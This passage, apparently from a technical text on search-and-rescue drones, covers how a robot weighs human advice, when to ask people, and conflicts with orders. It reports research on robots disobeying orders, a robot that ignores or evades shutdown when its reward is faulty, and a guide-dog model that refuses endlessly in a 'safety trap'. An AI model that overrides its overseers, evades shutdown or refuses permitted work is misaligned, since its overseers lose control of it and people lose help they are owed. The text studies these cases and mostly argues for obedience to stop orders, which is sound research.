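Learning λ doesn't solve this. Suppose the hiker is in A and the volunteer with the upside-down map says "go left" five times. With the five starting probabilities used for the ranger, a drone using the static model calculates a 99.8 per cent probability that he is on the left. Its average estimate of her λ also rises, from 3.0 to 4.6, because her advice is consistent and the drone has nothing to check it against. If the drone always searches the likeliest sector, it will search C and D four times each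 before it tries A, which it would have searched first without her advice.

A designer could add types with a negative λ. At −1, the probabilities for actions worth 5, 4 and 3 become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) tested a version of this in machine teaching, where a teacher program chooses examples for a learning program. When the teacher chose the least helpful examples, an ordinary learner could barely learn, but one that modelled the teacher with a negative coefficient improved steadily.

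That learner started with the correct sign for λ. If the drone thought λ = 5 and λ = −5 equally likely, "go left" would leave its belief at 0.30, because the adviser would be equally likely to say it whichever side was correct. To find out which kind of adviser it has, the drone would need to ask her something it can check, such as the way to a tent it has already found.

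## Deciding when to ask a person

Each call to a walker or a ranger takes time and interrupts someone, so the drone should ask only if an answer could change what it does next. The *value of information* is how much hearing the answer is expected to improve a decision, before accounting for the time and interruption.

Suppose the drone has enough battery for one search. Without asking, it should search A, where it will find the hiker with probability 0.40 × 0.8, or 0.32. It could first call the walker with a false-report rate of 0.2, who names the right sector with probability 0.73 and each wrong one with probability 0.09. The drone doesn't know what she will say, so it works out the best search after each possible answer:

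| Answer | Chance of this answer | Belief in the named sector | Chance of finding him there | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.346 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.234 |
| "B" | 0.282 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.175 |
| "C" | 0.218 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.117 |
| "D" | 0.154 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.058 |
| Total | 1.000 | | | 0.584 |

Asking raises the chance of success from 0.32 to 0.58, so the value of information is about 0.26. The question is worth asking if any drawbacks, such as delay, reduce the chance of finding the hiker by less than that. If every minute of waiting lowered the drone's chance of success by 0.01, it could wait up to 26 minutes for her answer before the delay cancelled the benefit. If she answers only 60 per cent of calls, the value falls to 0.16, and the drone may have to wait some time before it can conclude that she won't answer.

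### Answers that change nothing

The value depends heavily on how accurate the person is. In this table, the wrong answers are again equally likely:

| Chance of naming the right sector | Answers that would change the search | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "A" | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | none | 0 |
| 0.30 | none | 0 |
| 0.50 | "B" and "C" | 0.09 |
| 0.73 | "B", "C" and "D" | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | "B", "C" and "D" | 0.48 |

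Someone who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time and tells the drone nothing. Someone who is right 30 per cent of the time does tell it something. If she says "B", the probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.36, but A is still slightly ahead at 0.37, so the drone searches A anyway. The question is worthless for any accuracy between 0.20 and about 0.31, because no answer would change the search. Below 0.20, it has some value again, since hearing "A" would be a reason to search B. (This only works if the drone knows that she is usually wrong.)

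These figures assume that the drone asks one person and then makes one search. Planners often make this assumption, which they call *myopic*, because it keeps the calculation small, but it can lead them to undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. If two independent people are each right 30 per cent of the time and both say "B", then B becomes more likely than A, so asking both is worth something, though only about 0.004. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since a robot with ten possible questions could ask five in a row in 100,000 ways.

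### From oracles to people who may be out

*Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) proposed using the value of information to cope with human operators' limited time. Kaupp's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (2008), describes a robot that queries an operator only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The robot asks more when its beliefs are less certain, so its independence varies during a task. In a user study of a navigation task, this system outperformed ordinary remote driving, reduced the operators' workload and was easier to use. *Human-robot communication for collaborative decision making* (Kaupp, Makarenko and Durrant-Whyte, 2010) continued the work.

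A robot can also treat a question as one step in a longer plan. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) describes a robot that gets no observations from the world but can, at any step, ask an oracle for the exact state and take a fixed penalty. Assuming an oracle makes planning easier but overstates what people can tell a robot. A drone that treated the walker as an oracle would value her answer at 0.48 instead of 0.26, and would call her even if the penalty for calling were 0.40.

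Rosenthal and colleagues' office robot asks questions of people who may be out or mistaken. They also gave each person a location and a penalty for being interrupted. They surveyed 78 offices about how often the occupants were available, then planned a robot's trip through a part of the building with 37 offices. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the laboratory and lost 1 point for each answered question. Its plan took a longer route than necessary to pass people who were more likely to be in.

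Their model gives no penalty for a question that nobody answers, on the assumption that it didn't bother anyone. The robot can therefore try asking people who are often out. The assumption seems right when the robot knocks on the door of an empty office, but it is less realistic when the robot radios a ranger, who may have to stop and listen before deciding not to reply.

### Moving and asking together

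The office robot could ask only where it was. In the cops-and-robbers game, Burks and colleagues let their robot choose from many questions and ask while moving. Each action combines a movement with a question, such as moving east while asking whether the robber is in front of the fern. Questions refer to the left, right, front or back of an object because the person sees the rooms through cameras, which don't show compass directions.

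A search drone could save time in the same way by setting off for sector A while it calls the walker, and turning only if she names another sector. There is a 35 per cent chance that she will say "A", in which case the call adds no flying time.

Earlier planners usually chose the question that would most reduce the robot's uncertainty. Burks and colleagues instead chose the question that would most help the robot catch the robber. In the hiker's case, suppose a volunteer answers any yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time. "Is he in B?" and "Is he in A or B?" reduce the drone's uncertainty by the same amount under the standard measure, entropy. But the first question is worth 0.18 and the second only 0.11, because a "yes" to the second still leaves the drone choosing between the two most likely sectors.

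The number of possible questions makes planning difficult. The building had six rooms and ten objects, so a single plan would have had to compare 250 combinations of movement and question. Burks and colleagues therefore computed a separate plan for each room, with 20 to 40 combinations, and a higher-level plan for choosing which room to search and which to ask about. The room plans took a few hours to compute in advance, but the robot could then choose an action in a fraction of a second.

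Their robot earned 100 points for catching the robber and lost 1 for every step before that. Asking a question lost it no points, so it asked one at every step and planned only which question to ask. It also expected an answer every time. HARPS addressed this problem by including the chance of getting no answer.

### Twenty indoor chases

Burks and colleagues tested the method with two small wheeled robots, a cop and a robber, in a mock-up of a home. One participant watched through the security cameras and the cop's camera. The robber started in one of three rooms on a map she knew, or in one of two rooms on an unfamiliar map. For each starting room, the researchers ran one chase without human input, one in which the participant only volunteered remarks, one in which she only answered questions, and one in which she did both. The table shows how many seconds the cop took to catch the robber.

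| Robber's starting room | No human | Remarks only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, familiar map | 307 | 80 | 51 | 69 |
| Study, familiar map | 191 | 132 | 42 | 61 |
| Kitchen, familiar map | 123 | 87 | 75 | 40 |
| Billiard room, unfamiliar map | 176 | 86 | 87 | 46 |
| Study, unfamiliar map | 214 | 183 | 99 | 35 |
| Average | 202 | 114 | 71 | 50 |

Human input shortened the chase in every case. Without it, the cop mostly patrolled the hallway and looked into rooms along the way. For four of the five starting rooms, answers to the robot's questions helped more than volunteered remarks. Burks and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot chose useful questions. They also write that using both worked better than either alone, which is true of the averages, but for two of the three starting rooms on the familiar map, the cop was faster with answers only. The robber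 moved at random and each figure comes from a single run, so differences of 20 seconds could easily be luck. The trials had only one participant, so they also can't show how much the benefit varies between people.

The participant made mistakes in at least one run. After the robber had passed the study camera on its way to the kitchen, she sent several false observations in a row, and the cop's vague but reasonable belief quickly became wrong. Later in the run, she combined the views from the hallway camera and the cop's camera and correctly reported that the robber had gone into the dining room. The cop recovered largely because of this correction.

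She most often said, "The robber is in front of the cop." Burks and colleagues suspect she sometimes said this to urge the robot forward when she could see the robber in the distance. If so, she was using a report as a suggestion, and the robot couldn't tell. She also never mentioned many of the objects on the list, so a designer could probably shorten the list of questions without losing much.

### Learning when to call for help

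The models so far calculate the value of a question from known probabilities. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to estimate this value from experience. The robot explores unknown ground while a person supervises from a distance. If it gets stuck or goes round in circles, it can alert her, and she can mark a point on the map for it to drive to. The robot follows this recommended action without judging it.

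The researchers trained the robot on records of 134 simulated missions. A neural network predicts the long-run reward of alerting the person and of carrying on, using the robot's recent speed, its progress, a map of nearby obstacles and the time since its last alert. During training, the network also has to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. The difference between those two amounts is similar to the value of information, except that the person gives help instead of information.

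The robot earns a reward of 1 point for each step that explores new ground and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't. It earns between 6 and 11 points for an alert that leads to successful help. If nobody responds to an alert, the robot loses 1 point if it then makes progress anyway, but gains 1 if it stays stuck, because the alert then counts as justified. This last rule would also reward a stuck robot for repeatedly calling an absent operator.

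Jiang and colleagues compared this policy with three simpler ones in simulation. The first raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second asked for help whenever the robot's predicted progress on its own was low and predicted helpfulness was high enough. The third learned which situations called for an alert but didn't plan ahead. With expert operators, the robot explored 232 square metres under the new policy, compared with 199, 219 and 224 under the other three, respectively. With novices, it explored 217, compared with 190, 205 and 206.

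The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without human help to test whether the help itself made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the help led to progress it would not have made alone.

Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. During the sessions, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected.

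| | No alerts | Fixed-rule alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to successful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14 per cent more ground than with the fixed rule and interrupted people 37 per cent less often. People also reported a lower workload than in either of the other conditions. Participants said the alerts meant they didn't have to watch the robot constantly while they checked pictures, so a well-timed interruption can reduce work. The differences in recovery time and trust could be due to chance, and people rated both kinds of alert about equally useful.

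The outdoor study is better evidence than the indoor chases because 20 people each tried every condition. But it included only the fixed rule, not the two stronger alternatives from the simulation, so we don't know how much of the outdoor benefit depended on using a policy that plans ahead. The study also didn't measure how often people gave the robot bad directions.

### Uncertain planners

Jiang and colleagues list other triggers for asking a person that researchers have tried. Some robots ask when they perform worse than expected, some when they are unsure which action to take, and some before they enter a state from which they might not recover. A robot that uses a language model to turn instructions into plans can use the same ideas. The model can list the possible meanings of an instruction with a probability for each, and the robot can ask if none is likely enough.

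Suppose the coordinator tells the drone to search the hut by the lake, and there are two huts. The language model gives the nearer hut a probability of 0.7. If the drone follows a rule of asking whenever the best interpretation is below 0.8, it will ask. But if the huts are a minute apart, a wrong choice wastes very little time and the drone might as well check both. If going to the wrong hut would waste 20 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 20, or 6 minutes, so a one-minute question is well worth asking. At a probability of 0.9, the drone would not ask under this rule, although the expected loss would still be 2 minutes.

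In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of existing methods for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. They argue that confidence thresholds are brittle and need tuning for each task, and that other methods ignore how much is at stake. Their framework weighs the expected benefit of a question before the agent interrupts the user, but it still needs realistic probabilities. If the model gives the nearer hut a probability of 0.99 when it should be 0.7, the expected loss from guessing will be only 12 seconds, and the drone won't ask.

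### Queues, leading questions and tired helpers

Asking a person becomes less worthwhile when several robots share that person and have to queue. Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, simulated ten robots searching 1,000 cells for 100 objects. At each cell, a robot could accept its own detection or ask the operator, who was always right. The penalty was 30 points for an error and, for a request, 1.5 points for each place in the queue. The robots' sensors were right 70 per cent of the time, so a robot that accepted its own detection would lose 9 points on average (0.3 × 30). It should therefore join the queue in fifth place, where it would lose 7.5 points, but would gain nothing by joining in sixth, where it would lose 9.

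Jiang and Wang then gave the robots a model of human regret, which gives extra weight to outcomes that someone would be sorry to have chosen. The robots became more cautious and formed longer queues, with seven waiting at one point.

Both versions compare the operator with the robot's raw sensor reading, but the robot could do better than that reading without help. No cell had more than a 20 per cent chance of containing an object. Even after a detection, that chance was at most 37 per cent, so a robot that always answered "empty" would make fewer errors than its sensor. It would lose an average of 3 points per cell instead of 9, and it should ask the operator only when it is at the front of the queue. However, such a robot would never find anything. A real search should penalise a miss much more heavily than a false alarm, which would make the operator's help more valuable again.

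The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Suppose the drone asks a volunteer "Is he in A?" and assumes she answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. But she tends to agree with whatever it suggests, so she says "yes" 95 per cent of the time when he is there and 30 per cent of the time when he isn't. (These figures are invented.) After a "yes", the drone puts the probability of A at 0.86, but it should be 0.68. "Which sector did you see him in?" would avoid suggesting an answer. In the indoor chases, the robot's questions may have influenced the participant, and so may the coloured map that showed her the robot's belief.

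Too many questions can make later answers worse. Suppose a run of minor calls tires or annoys the walker, and her chance of naming the right sector falls from 0.73 to 0.50. The value of asking her where the hiker is then falls from 0.26 to 0.09. If the last of those calls was worth 0.05 and caused the whole decline, the drone lost more than three times what it gained. Rosenthal and colleagues' model gives each person a fixed accuracy and a fixed penalty per question, so it can't represent this loss. The exploring robot accounts for the time since its last alert, but the simulated operators in its tests responded at once and never tired.

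A designer could add the loss to the penalty for each question, or limit the number of calls per hour and save them for decisions that matter. But the limit shouldn't be so strict that the drone never learns who is worth asking, as happened to the learning robots in the four-rock game.

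## When an instruction conflicts with the robot's estimate

A coordinator orders the drone to search sector D, but the drone's own belief favours A. Like the ranger's suggestion, her order is evidence about the hiker. Say she picks the right sector with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. The drone first counts her order as evidence, then works out what one search of each sector would achieve:

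| Sector | Prior | Chance that she orders D | Posterior | Chance of finding him there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

D's probability has nearly doubled, but A is still twice as likely. If the battery allows only one search, obeying her lowers the chance of finding him by about 0.15 under the drone's model.

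If she were as reliable as the walker, who names the right sector with probability 0.73, the probability of D would again be 0.47. The drone would then choose D anyway, and there would be no conflict. With this prior, the two agree whenever she is right more than 57 per cent of the time. The dispute is therefore about how reliable she is, which the drone may know only from a handful of checked reports. If it assumes 0.4 when the truth is 0.73, searching A instead of D lowers its chance of searching the right sector by 0.19. That loss is larger than the gain from searching A if her reliability were in fact 0.4.

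### The case for departing from orders

The argument for letting a robot depart from an order has three premises: people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, a robot can infer those aims from what people tell it to do, and it can then find an action that serves those aims better than the one ordered.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) turned this argument into a mathematical model. At each step, a person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. Both have the same goal. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a drone might include speed and safety. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to learn them from her orders. She follows the noisy-rational model, so the better an action is, the more likely she is to order it. Milli and colleagues analyse a version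 in which each decision is independent of the ones before it.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to judge which reward weights are possible, averages over them, and takes the best action for that average. The paper proves that the second robot can expect to do at least as well as the first in every round, because it can always obey and departs from an order only when it expects another action to be better. The two robots behave identically only if the person always gives the best order.

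In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features. As it learned, its advantage over the obedient robot grew, and it obeyed less often until it followed only the orders that were best. With a more erratic person, the robot had more to gain in the long run but learned more slowly, because her orders were poorer evidence.

The first premise holds on a search, since even trained people miss targets and misjudge places. The second is less certain, because in the model the person already knows what the robot is trying to learn. The coordinator knows what she wants but not where the hiker is, so "search D", like the ranger's "go left", could reflect either her aims or her belief about his location. The third premise fails if the robot's model is wrong.

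### When the model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues tested robots that had the wrong set of features for modeling what a person cares about. A robot missing some of the relevant features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

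A missing feature can even make an order impossible to follow. A drone might have three routes to D and know only how long each takes and how good its view is. One route is best on both counts and one is worst on both. The coordinator orders the middle one because the others pass close to climbers whom the noise could startle. No weighting of time and view makes the middle route best, so a drone that always acts on its estimated weights would never take that route, however often she ordered it.

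How the robot estimates a person's weights also matters. A *maximum-likelihood* robot adopts whichever weights best explain her orders and ignores its prior. Milli and colleagues proved that, on a person's first order, this robot is at least as obedient as any other that acts on estimated weights. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how erratic she is. In the hiker's case, D is the sector that best explains "search D" whether the coordinator is right 40 or 73 per cent of the time, so a maximum-likelihood drone would go there either way. It would give up the 0.15 when the prior was right, but it wouldn't have to know how reliable she was.

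Milli and colleagues use this property in a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first it received. If the share is well below 100 per cent, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm robots with the right ones.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) replied that the proof of the robot's advantage requires correct beliefs about what the person might want, and that the trial period can't catch every error. In his counterexample, a robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. Once the robot is free to act, it performs the bad one every time.

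A robot can also mistake a gap in its own model for human error. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) introduces *situational confidence*, a measure that makes a robot learn less from corrections that none of its hypotheses can explain. But if a wrong hypothesis explains a correction fairly well, the robot can still attribute the remaining mismatch to slight human error. A drone with no information about the climbers might then treat the coordinator as error-prone and give her next order less weight.

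### What the coordinator hasn't said

The person giving the order may know something that the robot doesn't, and the reverse may be true as well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a software assistant that has obtained code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing scores 0:

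| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which earns an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. If the user and the assistant told each other what they knew, the average would be 2.

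Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. A search rarely works like that. The drone has the results of its own flights, and the coordinator has spoken to the hiker's family. Either could decide well after hearing everything from the other, but half-measures can have odd effects. In some cases, giving the person more information makes it best for the machine to defer to her *less*. (The proofs assume a perfectly rational person, a single decision and free communication, none of which a rescue team can count on.)

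### An operator who can't get through

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a confident robot can become impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and the person knows which one she wants. With two blocks in place, her shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. If she places it at the side, the robot reasons that someone building the other shape would have done so half the time. Its belief in her shape therefore rises from b to 2b ÷ (1 + b).

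That raises it only from 0.30 to 0.46, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. If she places her block on top instead, she helps build the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the wrong shape is above two-thirds, nothing she does with her blocks can stop the robot from finishing it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. The robot then treats a block at the side as a deliberate signal, which resolves its uncertainty. This would help the drone only if the coordinator chose her orders as signals, and she may be too busy to do that.

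The hiker's drone has a similar problem. Because repeating an opinion adds no evidence, A stays at 0.36 and D at 0.18 even if the coordinator says "search D" ten times. A drone acting only on these estimates would never go to D unless she gave it new facts. A command lets her change what the drone does without first changing its estimates.

### Teammates and responsibility

Other people also plan around an order. If the coordinator sends the drone to D and hears that it found nothing, she will lower her probability for D, to about 0.04 if she started from the drone's figure of 0.18. But if the drone searched A instead without telling her, nobody has looked in D, and she might not send anyone there for hours. A drone that departs from an order therefore has to announce it at once, even if its choice was better.

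Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues for giving machines some power to override instructions, but warns that an override that seems wrong to people can erode their trust even when it turns out well. If a drone uses a language model and its response to a request depends on the wording, a ground team can't make plans that rely on it. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, cites evidence that rewording a request without changing its meaning can shift how often such a system acts on it by tens of percentage points.

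Responsibility is harder to assign when the machine has discretion. US rules for small civil drones make a human, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight and give her final authority over it. If the drone could overrule her, she would be answerable for a search she had not ordered. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a machine should justify every refusal, and that a person who overrides one should show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. That seems reasonable for an illegal U-turn, but it would be a bad way to settle the choice between A and D, because a coordinator who had to accept liability whenever she overrode the drone might start giving way to it even when she was right.

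### Comply, object, ask or decide

The coordinator's error rates are the same as those of someone who knows where the hiker is a fifth of the time and otherwise picks a sector at random. Given that she said "D", the chance that she knows is only 0.09. The drone could ask why she chose D. If she answers honestly, it can search D when she has a good reason and A when she doesn't.

| Response | Chance of finding him in one search |
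|---|---|
| Comply | 0.15 |
| Comply, state the disagreement, and change course if she replies in time (60% of the time) | 0.28 |
| Search A without asking | 0.29 |
| Ask for her reason and wait for the answer | 0.36, less the cost of waiting |

Silent compliance does worst here because the drone's knowledge goes unused. Stating the disagreement takes one radio message and recovers nearly all of the benefit of disobeying, while leaving the decision with her. The message should give her something she can use, such as "A is twice as likely as D on my map. Do you have information about D?" She might have a reason unrelated to the hiker's position, in which case the drone should carry on to D.

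Asking her and waiting for an answer is the best option if she answers quickly. If a minute's delay again counts as a loss of 0.01, the drone could wait about seven minutes before searching A without asking would have been better. But the question has to make her think. If the drone just asks "Are you sure?" and she says yes out of habit, it still goes to D, only later. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found requests for confirmation in more than a third of the papers it covered. It also notes that unnecessary requests slow conversations down and frustrate people, so designers often train robots with a penalty for making them.

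Derner uses the harm that each mistake would do to calculate when a robot should ask about an instruction. His system, designed for robots controlled by language models, sorts instructions into four categories: clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only possible categories are clear and unsafe, the robot should carry out the instruction when the probability that it is safe exceeds 18/19, or about 95 per cent, refuse when that probability is below 40 per cent, and ask in between.

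On written household instructions, the system's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The tests used only text, with no robot in the field, and each decision took eleven calls to the language model instead of one. The system would accept "Search D" because the instruction is clear, feasible and safe. A search drone would need another category for orders that are probably mistaken, with a much smaller penalty than the one for unsafe orders.

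The remaining policy gives the drone discretion within limits that people set beforehand. In the process Mirsky describes, the robot works out its standing goals, the person's immediate goal and how she plans to reach it, then checks whether the plan conflicts with any of these goals. If it does, the robot can propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction to prevent harm. Mirsky says designers should define clearly where a machine may act on its own, and humans should keep ultimate control.

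Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a person should be able to overrule a machine's refusal that protects only her, but not one that protects bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. If the machine refuses because the task would damage it or be inefficient, they would let her overrule it only in an emergency. The disagreement about D is about efficiency, and a search for a missing person is an emergency, so the coordinator could overrule the robot.

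Even a limited power to refuse can leave a task unfinished. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog that obeys or refuses the actions its handler proposes. The dog gains a point for every harmful action it blocks but nothing for reaching the destination. If the pair enter an area from which no safe route leads to the goal, the dog can go on collecting points for refusals forever. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*. A drone with the same incentives might avoid every accident by refusing to fly in gusty wind, but leave the hiker to freeze. The dog in the model also knows exactly which actions are harmful, whereas a drone would sometimes misjudge the danger and block safe flights or allow dangerous ones.

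In most disagreements about where to look, the drone should comply while stating its objection, since a wrong search wastes only minutes and the coordinator can still change her mind. It should ask before complying if the flight would use most of the battery. Discretion is most useful when the drone has lost radio contact, if the team agreed beforehand what it may do. Ray and colleagues write that autonomous systems need to take "unquestioning direction" from an operator, yet their planner weighs the operator's preferences against the goal of finding the victim. These positions are consistent if "direction" means the operator's commands. Milli and colleagues, who proved the advantage of disobedience, also conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

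### Stop orders and safety boundaries

A robot should obey an order to stop without running any of these calculations. People need that order most when the robot's model is wrong, and a robot that uses a faulty model to decide whether to stop may keep going.

Carey shows this with a small game in which a robot has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, which would make it treat a large loss as a gain. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order, the expected result is negative whatever the person does, because in 5 per cent of games the faulty robot ignores her and loses 50 points. If its designers have hard-coded it to shut down on command, she can get an expected result of 0.9. In another version, the faulty robot can avoid the place where the shutdown order works, and it does, so the expected result is negative again. Carey therefore recommends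 a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a robot with no incentive to remove or evade it.

Scoring a coordinator's reliability would also weaken her control of the drone, as it would with any command. If she starts at Beta(8, 2) and stops the drone five times for helicopters that never come near it, her score falls from 0.80 to 0.53. The drone would then give less weight to her sixth stop command, even though the sixth helicopter is no less dangerous.

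The drone would gain little from judging stop orders anyway. If ignoring a justified stop is 100 times as bad as obeying a needless one, the drone should stop whenever the chance that the order is justified is above about 1 per cent. It would almost always stop if it calculated correctly, but an error might lead it to keep going when it should stop. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, similarly requires the stop function to override all others in every operating mode.

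Safety boundaries also belong outside the calculation, because the people they protect may have no other defence. But a mistaken boundary can do more harm than a mistaken stop. If each lost minute lowers the chance of finding the hiker by 0.01, a needless five-minute stop lowers it by 0.05. Suppose instead that a reliable witness has raised the probability that the hiker is in D to 0.47, and someone then closes D by mistake. The drone's best remaining search is A, its chance of success falls from 0.38 to 0.19, and the hiker could die in a sector the drone could have searched.

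Teams can reduce this harm without letting the drone overrule anyone. They can label each boundary with the reason for it, the name of the person who can lift it and a time to review it. As with the closed sector B, the drone can keep reporting how much probability lies inside. The review time should trigger a reminder rather than lift the boundary automatically, because the helicopter may be late. The team also has to decide in advance what the drone does when told to "stop". Hovering is usually safe, but a drone in a helicopter's path may need to descend or move away.

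## Testing a robot that takes advice

A rescue service can't tell from a successful demonstration whether a drone copes with false reports, because the walker's report may have been true. An assessor should run several versions of the drone on the same missions and change only how each version treats what people say.

### Four versions, the same missions

- The *lone robot* ignores all reports.
- The *full-trust* version uses the four-sector table and assumes that no report is false.
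- The *fixed-discount* version keeps the same share of its old belief after every report.
- The *full system* works out how likely each report is to be false.

The human reports are worth collecting only if the full system beats the robot working alone. It should also beat the fixed-discount version, since otherwise that simpler program would be enough. The simulated Mars survey compared the full system with the lone-robot, fixed-discount and full-trust versions, but *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* omitted the last two from its tests.

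The assessor should also vary the true false-report rate separately from the rate that the drone assumes. Suppose a walker makes one report and the drone then has enough battery for two searches. The table shows its chance of finding the hiker:

| True false-report rate | Lone robot | Full trust | Full system, assumes 0.2 | Full system, assumes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
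| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Full trust does worse than no advice once 60 per cent of reports are false, but the other differences are small. A drone with a fixed discount of 0.2 would choose the same two searches as the full system that assumes 0.2, whatever the walker said, so an assessor can't tell them apart on this mission. The assessor also needs longer missions with several reports.

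Small differences also take many runs to detect. If the true rate is 0.4, an assessor would need about 7,500 missions per version to have a good chance of noticing the gap between 0.62 and 0.64. Giving both versions the same hiding places, reports and camera misses cuts this to about 1,000, because most missions then end the same way for both. Burks and colleagues simulated 50 missions for each pairing of five true accuracies with five assumed ones. With so few runs, the results of two pairings would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before luck became an unlikely explanation.

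### Errors that follow a pattern

The table assumes that false reports are random. The assessor should repeat the test with the same share of false reports but with errors of other kinds:

- *systematic*: a volunteer reads her map upside down, so all her reports name the wrong side of the valley;
- *correlated*: three walkers pass on one false sighting;
- *badly timed*: a true sighting arrives two hours late, or a false one arrives when the drone has battery for only one more search;
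- *plausible*: a false report names sector A, where the drone already expected the hiker to be.

These errors can defeat a drone that handles random ones well. When three walkers repeat the same false report of D, a full system that treats the reports as independent will search D four times before it tries A. One that groups them as a single sighting will search D once. A plausible error also misleads the drone for longer than a surprising one. The drone searches A twice after a false "A", but searches D only once after a false "D". An assessor who invented only odd-looking false reports would miss this weakness.

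### What to measure

The main measures are the time to find the hiker, the share of missions in which the drone never finds him, the distance flown and the workload of the people involved. Failed missions must count towards the average time, for example at the full time limit. Otherwise, a drone that finds only the hikers who are easy to find will look fast. The assessor should also report the worst missions, since false reports may do little harm on average but ruin one search in twenty.

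Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) also gave participants a second task and recorded their speed and accuracy on it. If a coordinator does worse on routine map work while helping the drone, then helping it is taking attention she needs for the map work, even if she doesn't report feeling overloaded.

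### Checking the drone's doubts

A drone's ratings are *calibrated* if they match how often reports are false. For example, about 30 per cent of the reports it rates 30 per cent likely to be false should be false. To check this, the assessor saves each rating as soon as the report arrives, before any search changes the rating. She then groups reports with similar ratings and counts how many in each group were false. She has to check every report against the truth, not only the ones the drone tested.

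Suppose again that mistaken walkers tend to name the sectors where the coordinator expects the hiker, while the drone assumes that false reports are spread evenly. Out of 1,000 reports, the assessor would find:

| Sector named | Reports | Drone's rating | False reports | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 376 | 14% | 80 | 21% |
| B | 292 | 18% | 60 | 21% |
| C | 208 | 23% | 40 | 19% |
| D | 124 | 32% | 20 | 16% |

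The drone rates the most reliable reports as the most likely to be false. A check of the average would miss this, because 20 per cent of all reports are false and the drone's ratings average 19 per cent. An assessor can see the error only by checking each group of reports.

Each group needs plenty of reports. Among 50 reports rated 30 per cent, anywhere from 9 to 21 could be false by chance. The assessor should also check that false reports get higher ratings than true ones. A drone that rated every report 20 per cent likely to be false would be calibrated here, but its ratings wouldn't help the coordinator choose which witness to call back.

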